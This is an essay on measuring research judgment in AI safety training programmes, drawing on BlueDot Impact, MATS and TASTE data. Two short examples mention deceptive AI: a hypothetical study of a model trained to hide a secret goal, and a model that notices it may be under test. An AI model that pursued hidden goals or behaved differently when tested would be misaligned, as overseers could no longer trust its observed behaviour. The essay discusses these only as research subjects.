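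BlueDot also works directly on these other factors. BlueDot Impact said in its plan for 2024 that it worked with recruiters at partner organisations to find promising alumni for their open roles. It now offers career transition grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and enter the field. These may be very good ways of helping, but a person who enters the field with a grant has not shown better judgment than one who had to stay in their job. The same course will also place more of the same people when employers are hiring. BlueDot noted in its post on the 2022 cohort that graduates now had far more opportunities than before.

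Placement in AI safety work is still some evidence of research judgment. A research team that sets candidates a trial project sees how they work, and may turn down those who waste a week on an uninformative experiment. But BlueDot counts these hires together with all other full-time AI safety work, and doesn't break the total down by how people got the work.

### The figures for 2025 and 2026

BlueDot Impact's later figures are larger but come with less explanation. In a 2025 job advert, it said it had trained about 5,000 people, that around 1,000 of them worked in "high-impact jobs", and that it planned to place another 1,000 that year. In 2026, it said on its home page that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". It did not define an impactful role there or say which graduates it counted, how many there were, or how it found out about their jobs.

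These numbers are hard to compare because the advert's figures, which work out at 20%, count everyone who held such a job at the time, however long after the course, while the 25% covers only roles that people took within six months. It is unclear whether the higher rate means that BlueDot had become better at placing people, counted only some courses or recent graduates, or defined an impactful role more broadly. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, picks out the 25% figure in an audit of 17 programmes, none of which had published a comparison group.

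The six-month period is also a problem because BlueDot Impact selects people who seem likely to act within it. It advises people considering the AGI Strategy course to ask themselves, "Will I act on this fully within six months?" It also looks for applicants who are already applying for roles, attending events or building things. This is sensible if places are limited, but a programme that selects people this way should expect many of them to act within six months, however little it teaches them.

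Jamie Bernardi, who used to run AI Safety Fundamentals, wrote in 2024 that people take a course because they are already interested, "so you'll never know the counterfactual" of which steps they took because of it (quoted in Thomas-Walters).

### The case for counting placements anyway

Organisers can reasonably reply that they are trying to build a field and that they set out to produce placements. BlueDot Impact's *About us* gives its mission as building "the workforce that protects humanity", and says it finds people who could help and supports them to work full-time on the most important problems. In a profile on a recruitment site, BlueDot Impact says it aims to get people working on those problems, not only to educate them. If too few people work on AI safety, a course that makes someone better at judging papers but leaves them in their old job has failed by this standard.

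Many of the people the field needs are not researchers. BlueDot's recent AGI Strategy participants include teachers, lawyers and community organisers. A good operations manager may help a research team a great deal without choosing an experiment, so it would be strange to evaluate the course that recruited her by her research judgment.

Helping people enter the field sooner also has value. In a comment on Thomas-Walters's audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS says that the programme's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to recruit only people who would otherwise have stayed out. If powerful AI systems are a few years away, a researcher who starts a year earlier may contribute much more, even if they would have joined eventually. Another commenter points out that a selective programme saves employers time, because they can use admission to help judge candidates.

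These arguments justify counting placements as a measure of recruitment, but they don't make placements a good measure of how much the field gains. Thomas-Walters argues that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got there otherwise and nobody equally good would have taken the job. BlueDot's estimate of 20 people addresses the first condition but not the second. If an organisation had three equally strong candidates for one post, it would have gained little from the course that trained the one it hired.

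The value of placing someone in a research job also depends on what they choose to work on. In the same discussion, a commenter notes that people seriously disagree about whether RLHF, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, has been good or bad for AI safety. If capable, well-meaning researchers can spend years on work that turns out to be harmful, then the organizers of a course that sends 100 people into research have reason to care how well those people choose research directions.

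### Asking for reasons as well

Belief surveys would reveal more about judgment if participants also explained their estimates. Suppose Ana got her initial 10% by multiplying three probabilities: a 50% chance that companies build AI systems capable of taking control from people, a 40% chance that such systems would try, and a 50% chance that safeguards would then fail. After the course, she raises the first two to 60% and 50% and leaves the third unchanged, which gives 15%, but she reports an overall estimate of 30%. Her stated reasons explain only 5 points of the 20-point increase. She may have thought of another route to catastrophe, which a facilitator can ask her about, or she may have been influenced by the group's mood.

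*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (Field, 2025) comes closer to this than the Harvard survey did. Field surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, most of them academics, and asked how far they agreed with nine statements, including that people can always turn off badly behaved AIs and that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. Respondents rated the statements before and after reading a randomly assigned text. Three of the four texts were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. The ratings from the fourth group show how much answers change when people are asked the same questions twice.

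Asking about separate statements can show which part of an argument a person accepts, but Field found that answers tended to cluster. People who thought catastrophic risks were overstated also tended to think that AIs would be mere tools and that people could turn them off. These claims support one another, so it is reasonable to hold them together. But if course participants changed their minds about all of them at once, an organiser would want to know whether they had weighed each claim or adopted another group's views as a whole.

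Participants could also write down what would change their minds. Ben, whose estimate is 30%, might say he would drop to 20% if researchers ran his paired comparison on five leading models and found no gap in any of them. Ana might say she would need proof that AI is safe. Ben's answer is easier to test because it names a result that could turn up next month. An organiser could later show him a real result and see whether he changes his estimate as he said he would. Under the probability rule, a participant who can think of several findings that would raise her estimate and none that would lower it has either missed something or set her estimate too low.

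None of this would require much new teaching. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course promises to give participants "an opinion on which threats matter", and already includes sessions called "Examining the objections" and "Your assessment of the situation". Organisers could collect participants' assessments on the first day and again after the session on objections. BlueDot Impact's *Context Week*, a four-day residential experiment with 24 people in September 2026, included debates in which participants argued assigned positions. A recording of such a debate would show whether a participant can make the best case for a view she rejects, which her probability estimate alone cannot show.

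Participants could still learn to write impressive reasons without believing or using them. A fluent writer might repeat the course's best arguments, and someone else might consistently follow a foolish rule for changing her mind. Organisers can check whether Ana's numbers multiply correctly without knowing anything about AI, and they can eventually score near-term predictions against events. But they need someone whose judgment they already trust to decide whether 40% was a sensible figure for Ana's second step, or whether Ben chose the right experiment to base his opinion on.

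## Judging proposals and agendas against an expert key

Organisers can ask experienced researchers to score a set of research proposals, then ask participants to judge the same proposals without seeing the scores. The researchers' scores are the expert key, and a participant's result is how often she agrees with it. MATS already gives some applicants a test of research taste, and a course could set a similar exercise on its first and last days. Participants would have to choose between research directions, which none of the surveys asked them to do.

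### From two proposals to a score

Suppose participants read two proposals for interpretability research. In the first, the catalogue project, researchers would use a standard tool to split a language model's internal activity into thousands of patterns, then have another model label each one. In the second, the hidden-goal project, researchers would train a model to pursue a secret goal and ask two teams to find it. One team could use the interpretability tool, while the other could only chat with the model.

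Three experienced researchers score both proposals from 1 to 5. They give the catalogue 2, 3 and 4, and the hidden-goal project 4, 4 and 3. Two of the three prefer the hidden-goal project, so it becomes the right answer. Ben gets the point because he scores the catalogue 2 and the hidden-goal project 4. He thinks the catalogue would produce a long list of labels whether or not they were useful, while the hidden-goal project would show how much the tool helps by including a team without it.

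Ana prefers the catalogue and gets no credit. She may have had a good reason. For example, a goal that researchers plant on purpose could be much easier to find than one that arises by accident. The third researcher may have had the same thought.

A participant who answers 30 of these pairs and matches the key on 18 has an accuracy of 60%. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.6 × 0.4/30), or about 9 percentage points. Her true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 42% to 78%, so she could be guessing or very good. If she answers 30 different pairs after the course, the change in her score has a standard error of about 13 points, which is too large to distinguish a 10-point gain from luck. Cutting the error on a single score to 3 points would take about 270 pairs. Even at six minutes a proposal, she would need more than 50 hours,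 longer than BlueDot's whole technical course.

A group's average score is steadier than one person's, but if everyone answers the same 30 pairs, one mistake in the key affects them all. The pairs used at the end of the course may also be easier than those used at the start. Organisers can balance out any difference in difficulty by making two versions of the test and giving each version first to half the group.

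### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

The best evidence on whether experienced researchers agree about AI safety proposals comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026). *TASTE* compared AI models' judgments with researchers' to find out whether models could judge proposals well enough to help automate safety research. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs of proposals, and most of the others did no better than chance. Course organisers will be more interested in how much the researchers agreed with one another.

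Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that professional researchers had written for a four-month fellowship. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to work out what questions might have motivated these proposals, added some questions of their own, and kept 45. The model then wrote three new proposals for each question, 135 in all, each a little under 300 words. Ten researchers from MATS and Constellation, an independent research centre, judged the new proposals. They had between six months and four years of AI safety experience.

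Four researchers privately scored the proposals for each question. A score of 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, 3 meant something a MATS scholar might pitch over lunch, and 5 meant an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. The researchers also rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs, and each revised their own scores.

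To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. Two researchers who had talked each other into the same opinion therefore did not count as agreeing. These are the results for proposals that answered the same question:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
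| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Course staff who used these private scores as the key would learn almost nothing about participants' judgment, because an experienced researcher would also score about 53%.

Discussion did not raise agreement overall, only where researchers ended up strongly confident. The 68% agreement in those cases comes from about 60 comparisons, half of which involved one researcher's preferences. Still, discussion seems to have added something beyond combining scores, since agreement was 57% when Baig and colleagues averaged confident researchers' private scores with their partners'.

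### What the filters remove

Baig and colleagues then selected the pairs on which they expected researchers to agree. They began with every pair of proposals that the same researcher had scored, including proposals that answered different questions, and kept a pair only if that researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion. This removes judgments on subjects the researcher did not know well. It also bases the key on the judgments of the most confident researchers, and four of the ten supplied none of the final answers.

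They also required the scores to differ by at least two points, which removed close calls. For strongly confident judgments on the same question, this raised agreement from 68% to 83%, but left only 18 comparisons. For proposals that answered different questions, it raised agreement from 64% to 79%.

At this stage, they had 166 pairs, and one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. This left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals. The limit also reduced the influence of one researcher, who had supplied 110 of the 166 answers but supplied 38 of the final 92. A second researcher supplied 27 of the final answers.

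In the invented example, the researcher who scored the proposals 2 and 4 could put the pair into the test, with the hidden-goal project as the right answer, but the one who scored them 4 and 3 could not because those scores are too close. The second researcher's disagreement would lower the estimate of agreement, but a participant who agreed with that researcher would still get no credit.

Baig and colleagues estimate agreement on the final pairs of proposals at 77%, using the 85 pairs on which the other researchers' scores did not tie. Often, nobody in the other discussion pair had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from someone who had scored it and compared the two. Counting only the cases where one person had scored both proposals gives 83%, but covers 50 of the 92 pairs. The estimate could have been anywhere from 70% to 82% if they had dropped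 different pairs when limiting repeats.

The 77% therefore describes agreement on cases that confident people considered clear. The proposals were also mostly mediocre. Of 1,071 scores in the full data, nearly three-quarters were 2s or 3s and only 20 were 5s. A participant who does well on these pairs has shown she can tell a weak proposal from a passable one, but she might still be poor at choosing between two good ones.

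The researchers also worked quickly, with 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. One critic objected that this is too little time to form a considered opinion, and the recorded discussions partly support the objection. Baig and colleagues had a model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. It attributed 17% to someone misreading the proposal, 6% to text that both researchers found confusing, and 9% to someone not knowing about relevant earlier work. More time would probably have settled many of these.

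More time would help less with the 23% of disagreements that came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise. Another 21% arose because the researchers weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Experiments could eventually settle the disagreements over expectations, but sensible people can disagree indefinitely about how to weigh importance against feasibility.

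### Agreement among grant reviewers

Reviewers in other fields also disagree about proposals. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, studied 134,991 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. Average reliability ranged from 0.50 to 0.65 across the funders, below the 0.75 that researchers commonly call good.

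Earlier studies found that individual reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.17 to 0.37. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that, at those levels, a funder would have to average the scores of 6 to 15 reviewers to reach 0.75. An organiser who wanted ten researchers to spend ten minutes on each of 60 proposals would need 100 hours of their time in total.

Adjusting for harsh and generous reviewers would reduce this work only a little, because stable differences between reviewers accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the rest was specific to the application or unexplained. Choosing specialists may not help either, since reviewers picked for their expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members.

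Reviewers sometimes agree closely, however. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a European Union research programme, found very high agreement, even between reviewers' independent scores. The high quality of proposals to this highly competitive programme may partly explain the result.

Reviewers also seem to agree more easily about which proposals to reject. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether a poorer application deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time for a top-scoring one. Part of this difference comes from the scale, which has much more room below the funding line than above it. But *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a similar problem in a reanalysis of US health research grants. Review scores could identify the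 top 2% of grants, but for two grants between the top 2% and the top 20%, the better-scored one was more successful only about 54% of the time.

An expert key is likely to be most reliable when it marks a proposal as bad. Newcomers need to learn to recognise bad proposals, so this skill is worth testing. But choosing among several reasonable projects is harder, and experts' scores may give a researcher little help with it.

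### Ideas before and after the work

Experts can also agree about a proposal and be wrong. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether ratings of research ideas change after the ideas are carried out. They took 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 19 from researchers and 24 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Expert reviewers had already scored the ideas as written proposals. Si and colleagues randomly assigned the ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each on the experiments and wrote short papers. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then scored the papers.

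Before the work, the model's ideas averaged 5.4 out of 10 overall and the human ideas 4.6. Afterwards, the model's ideas averaged 3.4 and the human ideas 4.0. With only 43 projects, the final difference could be due to chance, but the scores for the model's ideas clearly fell further. In most cases, scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated. Among the model's ideas, those that reviewers found more exciting beforehand tended to produce less exciting papers.

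The reviewers' comments help explain why. When they judged only the written ideas, they often assumed that a method would work, or made their praise conditional on it. One reviewer liked a plan to have native speakers check a model's answers for cultural fit. The researcher who ran the project used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer complained that without human checks it was hard to know whether the answers had improved. Researchers dropped the human study from six of the model's ideas in this way, but excluding those ideas did not change the main result. More often, the finished papers revealed disappointing results, missing comparisons and high computing costs that the earlier reviewers had overlooked or could not have known about.

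The weak correlation makes the early ratings look somewhat worse than they were. If each set of scores had a reliability of 0.5, the two sets would correlate at only 0.5 even if the quality of the ideas had not changed. The later scores also depend on how well the researcher carried out the work. A prompting method is much narrower than an AI safety agenda, so the results may not apply to judging agendas.

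They are still a warning about using TASTE's answers as a key, because a model wrote all of its proposals and the researchers judged them only on paper. A safer key might use ideas that people have already carried out. Si and colleagues released their data, so an organiser could show participants two of the original ideas and ask which one reviewers preferred after the experiments.

### Conformity to current opinion

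The central objection to an expert key is that a high score may show only that a participant has learned what researchers currently think. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each researcher independently finds it with probability p. Two researchers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Agreement of 77% would mean that each is right about 87% of the time. A participant who was always right would score about 87%, because the key would be wrong on the other 13% of pairs.

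That is the optimistic case because it ignores the shared biases that Bowkis and colleagues warn of. Researchers in a small field have the same mentors, read the same posts and often work in the same offices, and a mistake they all make raises their agreement without making the key more accurate. Any panel at the time would have given low scores to the ideas that Szegedy remembers everybody calling useless.

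The instructions in TASTE encourage some conformity. Baig and colleagues asked the researchers for preferences "that an experienced AI alignment researcher in that domain would agree with". They also described a proposal that deserves a 5 as one that would make a good post on Anthropic's alignment blog. A participant might improve her score by reading that blog for a week and learning what its writers like.

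When Baig and colleagues showed AI models examples of the researchers' scores and comments, some models often took a similar shortcut by looking for each researcher's favourite techniques and basing their predictions on those. Participants might also do quite well by following a simple rule, such as always choosing the less familiar proposal. The answers correlated more strongly with the models' ratings of which proposal was newer (about 0.4 to 0.5) than with their ratings of which was more important (0.2 or less).

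Conformity has some value in a newcomer. Someone who proposes an experiment that another team published two years ago should learn to agree with the people who know about it. But a course taught by people who share the panel's opinions could raise scores by passing on those opinions, without helping anyone judge a proposal the panel had never discussed.

One reply is to keep only the questions on which a large and varied panel agrees. *Evaluation of Situational Judgment Tests in student selection in Indonesia* describes a test built this way, which asks medical school applicants how they would respond to difficult situations. A panel of 102 experts and 20 medical students answered the draft questions. The test's developers kept the 412 on which at least 70% of the panel gave answers on the same side of the scale, and dropped 176. This method protects participants from one expert's unusual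 opinions, but not from mistakes that most experts make. In AI safety, it would also remove many of the disputes between agendas that newcomers most need to practise judging.

Another reply is to score participants' reasons as well as their choices. Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020), in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, had medical students explain their answers to questions about uncertain cases and compared these explanations with an expert panel's. They counted how often students got credit through correct reasoning, and how often those who got no credit had reasoned badly. A course could do the same with research proposals. Ana would then get some credit for seeing that a planted goal may be too easy to find, and a participant who chose the hidden-goal project because it sounded exciting would lose some.

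Grading participants' reasons takes much longer than counting how many of their choices match the key, and graders bring their own opinions. But graders can often recognise a good argument for a conclusion they reject, and such an argument earns no credit under a key that lists only the experts' preferences.

### Giving credit for several answers

A third possibility is to accept several defensible answers. Medical schools have tried this with the script concordance test. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes it as a way to assess reasoning in ambiguous situations. Students read about a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment. They are then given new information and rate how it affects that option, usually from −2 (much less likely or suitable) to +2 (much more likely or suitable). A panel of experts answers the same questions, and students get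 more credit for answers that more of the experts chose.

A version for AI safety might test how a participant responds to evidence by describing a team that believes its model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. The team then discovers that in a fifth of its test questions, the model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. Suppose that six of ten experts answer −1, three answer −2 and one answers 0. The score for each answer is usually the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer, so a participant gets 1 point for −1, half a point for −2 and about 0.17 for 0.

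Some evidence suggests that these tests measure a skill that grows with experience. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, third-year medical students averaged 64.0, fourth-year students 68.9 and a group of 13 general practitioners 70.4. But doctors also absorb more of their profession's opinions over time, so rising scores could also reflect conformity. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which used a panel of 13 geriatricians, states that its scores reflect agreement with pooled expert opinion, not with an external standard.

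The choice of panel also affects the scores. *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students* scored 985 students against three panels of 20. The median was 69.1 when junior doctors in training supplied the answers, 67.1 with less experienced qualified doctors and 65.4 with experienced ones. These differences are small, but changing the panel between the start and end of a course could create a false gain or hide a real one. TASTE's researchers, some of whom had only six months of experience, might likewise produce a different key from people who have led research teams for a decade.

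The most serious criticism comes from *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores* (Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage, 2013), which argues that giving partial credit in this way makes the key illogical. Suppose five experts say a finding supports the team's belief and five say it counts against that belief. Both answers earn full credit although they contradict each other, while a participant who thinks the finding makes no difference gets nothing.

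Lineberry and colleagues also found that studies of the test's reliability had mostly ignored how scores would change with a different panel or on a different day. In one set of results they reanalysed, a student who chose the midpoint for every question would have beaten most of those who used the scale properly. Answers near the middle earn more credit on average, partly because of how test-makers choose the questions. Lineberry and colleagues recommend against this way of scoring.

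Test-makers can limit the number of questions for which the panel's most common answer is 0, the midpoint. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* found that this reduces the advantage of always choosing the midpoint, but warned that it could make the test less representative. Researchers often get results that should not change their minds, and a test that left most of these out would teach participants to overreact. A course could avoid part of the problem by asking participants to choose between two experiments, with no midpoint option.

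### A mentor and a list of ideas

All these tests give participants someone else's ideas to judge, whereas the mentor exercise in Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* starts with the researcher's own ideas. The mentor rates each idea from 1 to 10. The researcher thinks about the ratings, then discusses with the mentor any they still disagree on.

Olah meant this as practice, but it could also produce two measurements. If Ana rates her ideas before she sees the mentor's ratings, the correlation between her ratings and the mentor's shows whether she can tell her better ideas from her worse ones. The mentor's average rating shows how good the ideas are in that mentor's opinion. Ana could improve on one measurement without the other, for example if her ideas are about as good as before but she has learned which to drop.

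To measure a course's effect, Ana would write ten ideas at the start and ten at the end. The organisers would shuffle the two lists together before a mentor rated them, so that a mentor who hopes the course worked could not favour the later ideas. It would also help if the mentor had not taught her. Over weeks of conversation, Ana may have learned which ideas her own mentor likes, and that alone could raise the ratings of her later ideas.

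Ten ideas are too few for a precise result. Even if Ana's ratings were unrelated to the mentor's, the correlation would exceed 0.3 about one time in five. Having a second mentor rate the same ideas would at least show how much the result depended on the first mentor.

Computer scientist Sergey Gorbunov, one of the people Olah collected advice from, tells junior researchers not to listen to established ones at all, because they have their own agendas. He adds that readers can turn this advice against itself. Olah instead suggests that researchers question the taste of their whole community. He asks them where it has been wrong over the last few years, and whether they can state the strongest version of a neighbouring school's beliefs.

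### Explaining an agenda to its supporters

A course can test that last ability directly with an ideological Turing test, sometimes called an intellectual Turing test. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the test on Econlib (2011), where he called the ability to state opposing views as well as their supporters do "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom". He offered to join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, would try to pass as a libertarian in the same way.

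Suppose Ana, a participant in an AI safety course, thinks AI control is a distraction. She might have to write a page in favour of it, including a reply to its strongest critics. Organisers would mix her page with five by people who work on AI control, and ask ten others who work on it to pick out the impostor. If these judges were only guessing, each would have a one-in-six chance of picking her page, so it would get one or two votes on average. If five or six of them picked it, she would have missed something that supporters recognise.

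A simpler version involves no deception. A reader commenting on another post at Econlib (2011) described a series of debates in which each speaker first had to restate the opponent's position to the opponent's satisfaction. A facilitator could run this in a discussion group in ten minutes. The organisers of the Alignment Mapping Program could have sent participants' models of established researchers' approaches to those researchers and asked them what was wrong with the models.

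The key is more likely to be right here than in a test of proposals, because the people who work on an agenda know what they believe and why, whereas nobody knows for certain which agenda will make AI safer. Conformity is also less of a worry, since a participant who has absorbed only her own group's opinions will do badly at explaining another group's.

Passing is easier for some people than for others. One of Caplan's readers suspected that people with minority views have an advantage because they hear the majority's arguments all the time. Someone who works on an unpopular agenda probably knows the case for the popular ones, so it would be fairer to compare participants with their own earlier attempts than with one another. A skilled writer can also imitate a group's vocabulary, and a language model can now do much of this for her, though live questions would make such imitation harder.

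Multicore's LessWrong page *Ideological Turing Tests* describes passing the test as a sign that someone deeply understands the opposing view. But Ana could explain five agendas perfectly and still choose the worst. The exercise would come closer to measuring judgment if she also had to name a result that should make supporters of AI control lose confidence in it, and those supporters then said whether they agreed. If they did, she would have found an experiment that both sides have a reason to run.

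## Mentors' ratings and a judgment test compared with them

A score on a judgment test is more convincing if it predicts something outside the test. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS could compare applicants' scores on its research-taste test with mentors' decisions about whom to work with. It also has several years of mentors' ratings of the fellows they supervised, which help show how good a criterion a mentor's opinion is.

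### The taste test and the rankings

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. MATS used a language model to screen out those who clearly fell short, then gave the rest an application score using AI-graded rubrics. On the empirical track, research skills made up 50% of this score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. People who scored well could apply to individual streams, each led by one or more mentors with a shared agenda. Each stream then ranked the applicants it wanted.

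Many of the empirical streams also used the taste test. Applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction, the "nanobot scenario", in two parts. MATS gave each of them a score and one of four grades, or flagged them for misusing AI. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* gives these results:

| Grade | Applicants | Ranked by at least one stream | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 26 (47%) | 64.4 |
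| Meets expectations | 173 | 49 (28%) | 53.2 |
| Near expectations | 91 | 19 (21%) | 45.9 |
| Below expectations | 50 | 6 (12%) | 34.6 |
| Flagged for AI misuse | 24 | 3 (12%) | 64.2 |

Streams ranked 103 of the 393 people who took the test and did not rank the other 290. Among the 29,870 possible pairs of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked applicant had the higher test score in about 63%, which gives an AUC of 0.634 (95% confidence interval 0.570 to 0.694). The application score had an AUC of 0.624 for the same people. The two scores predicted who would be ranked about equally well, although they were almost uncorrelated with each other (correlation 0.03).

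An AUC of 0.634 still leaves a lot of overlap between the scores of ranked and unranked applicants. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports that ranked applicants averaged 54.2 on the test and unranked applicants 50.4. A mentor who considered only people in the top grade would have missed three-quarters of the applicants that streams ranked. The gap between the top and bottom grades is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between 28% and 21% in the middle could easily be.

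Because the two scores are nearly unrelated, using both should work better than using either alone. In MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the taste test to the application score raised the AUC from 0.624 to 0.669. The interval for this gain runs from −0.005 to 0.095, so the test may have added nothing.

The analyses that contain these figures are unsigned, dated 10 May 2026 and published on a stand-alone website. MATS (2026) is almost certainly their source, because they use application records and mentor evaluations that an outsider would not have. A mention of details "saved to project memory" suggests that an AI agent did some of the work. MATS confirms on its own website that it tests applicants' research taste, but it publishes no results there. Some of the written summaries contradict the tables beside them, and the tables are safer to rely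 on. In one summary, for example, applications explain less than 25% of the variation in mentors' ratings, but in the table the figure is 34% for one cohort and 26% for another.

### What a ranking shows

An AUC clearly above 0.5 shows that the test measures something only if mentors ranked applicants without seeing their scores. Mentors probably did see them, since streams had opted in to the test, and *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes streams looking past high scores when there was evidence of AI misuse. If mentors used the scores to rank applicants, the AUC would be above 0.5 even if the scores were random numbers.

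However, work-test scores do not always predict rankings. Policy and governance applicants in the same cohort took a writing test. MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* reports an AUC of 0.533 for that test among 82 people, with an interval of 0.378 to 0.685. That is no better than chance, though the sample is small and mentors may have relied on the two tests to different degrees. MATS would have to hide the scores until mentors had finished ranking to find out whether the taste test measures something they notice for themselves.

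The test was also optional. Another 398 empirical applicants reached the same stage without taking it, and streams ranked 11% of them, compared with 26% of those who took it. Those who took it also had better application scores, averaging 2.68 against 2.25. This self-selection could bias the AUC in either direction, although *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* concludes that it makes the AUC look too high. Keen applicants may have worked harder on both the test and their applications to streams, which would raise the AUC. But if weak candidates skipped the test, those who remained would be more alike and harder to tell apart, which would lower it.

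Selection also makes the comparison between the taste test and the application score unfair. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that the application score had an AUC of 0.82 among all empirical applicants, but 0.68 among those who reached the final stage. MATS had already used the score to remove the weakest applicants, which left less variation for it to predict. The taste test matched the application score only within this filtered group.

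The application score is also not a demanding standard among people who get that far. One stream, run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI, gave its applicants a five-hour research-engineering task that it had designed independently of MATS's rubric. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.046 between the application score and results on this task among the 87 people who completed it. They had all passed several earlier cuts, so the correlation would probably be higher among applicants in general.

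A ranking also reflects much besides research judgment. An applicant counts as ranked if at least one stream wants them, and MATS doesn't limit how many streams a person can apply to, so applying to more streams gives them more chances to be ranked. MATS also found that streams working on control and oversight gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills, while interpretability streams valued mathematics and research skills.

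Above all, a ranking is a mentor's opinion of an applicant they haven't yet worked with. MATS already knows that a test can predict such opinions without predicting later ones, because applicants in earlier cohorts took a coding test from the company CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* shows that the test predicted admission in three successive cohorts, with AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78. But among those admitted, its correlations with mentors' later ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02.

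Coding ability may still be useful to a MATS fellow. MATS reported at the time that 40% of accepted scholars in the winter 2023–24 cohort had a perfect CodeSignal score, compared with 15% of applicants. The test could not distinguish between scholars with perfect scores, and mentors rarely had the chance to rate people who had failed it badly. Although the test predicted admission, this was no evidence that it would predict research performance, and the same is true of the taste test.

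References followed a similar pattern. Having a referee from an AI safety organisation strongly predicted that a stream would rank an applicant. But among the 59 fellows from the previous cohort covered in MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, having such a referee did not help predict mentors' ratings once reviewers' scores were taken into account.

The summer 2026 programme was due to finish in August, so MATS should now be able to compare fellows' taste scores with their mentors' ratings. But if 60 of the people who took the test became fellows, the correlation would have a standard error of about 0.13, so a true correlation of 0.2 would be hard to tell from zero.

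For its winter 2027 cohort, MATS has moved the assessments to an earlier stage, where they help decide who may apply to streams. Few people with low taste scores will then become fellows, which will make the test look less predictive than it is, as happened with CodeSignal. One solution would be to let a few low scorers through at random. MATS has made exceptions before, advancing 118 people with low application scores in summer 2026. It found that streams ranked 11% of them.

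### How consistent the scores are

The taste test's two parts give some idea of its reliability. Applicants' scores on them had a correlation of 0.64, MATS found. The whole test is twice as long as either part, so its total score should be more reliable. If the parts correlate at r, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the whole as

2r / (1 + r) = (2 × 0.64) / (1 + 0.64), or about 0.78.

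On this estimate, 78% of the variation in total scores comes from lasting differences between applicants, and 22% from chance.

The formula assumes that errors on one part are unrelated to errors on the other, which is doubtful if the same grader, human or AI, marked both. Suppose that 45% of the variation in scores on each part comes from applicants' judgment, 19% from how much the grader likes each applicant's writing style, and 36% from luck on that part alone. Judgment and style affect both parts equally, so the parts still correlate at 0.64 and the formula still gives 0.78.

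Adding the two scores together multiplies the variance they share by four but only doubles the variance from luck, which is separate for each score. The total has 180 units of variance from judgment, 76 from the grader's preferences and 72 from luck. Judgment accounts for 55% of these 328 units, and a different grader would rank many applicants differently.

The two parts may share more than a grader's preferences. Both concern the same scenario, so an applicant who knows something about nanotechnology may do well on each. Undetected AI help on both parts would also raise the correlation between them. MATS would get a better estimate by giving some applicants a second scenario on another day and having someone else mark it.

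Even with the optimistic reliability of 0.78, the test is too noisy to measure one person's progress on a course. Judging by the averages for each grade, scores had a standard deviation of roughly 10 points. A participant whose judgment stayed the same would therefore typically see her score change by 6 or 7 points between two equally difficult versions of the test, which is nearly the gap between the average "near expectations" and "meets expectations" scores. With a reliability of 0.55, the typical change would be over 9 points.

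### Answers written with AI

The 24 applicants flagged for misusing AI averaged 64.2, nearly the same as the 64.4 average among applicants in the top grade. Without the flag, most of them would presumably have looked like the best judges of research in the pool.

MATS bans language models from every part of the application unless a test explicitly permits them, and says it monitors for their use and may disqualify people for it. The flagged group's low ranking rate may therefore reflect disqualifications as well as mentors' scepticism. Because this group had high scores but a low ranking rate, excluding it would probably raise the test's AUC a little.

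Applicants who used AI without being caught are the larger problem. If their answers were as good as the flagged group's, most of them will have received the top grade. Ten such applicants would make up nearly a fifth of everyone with that grade.

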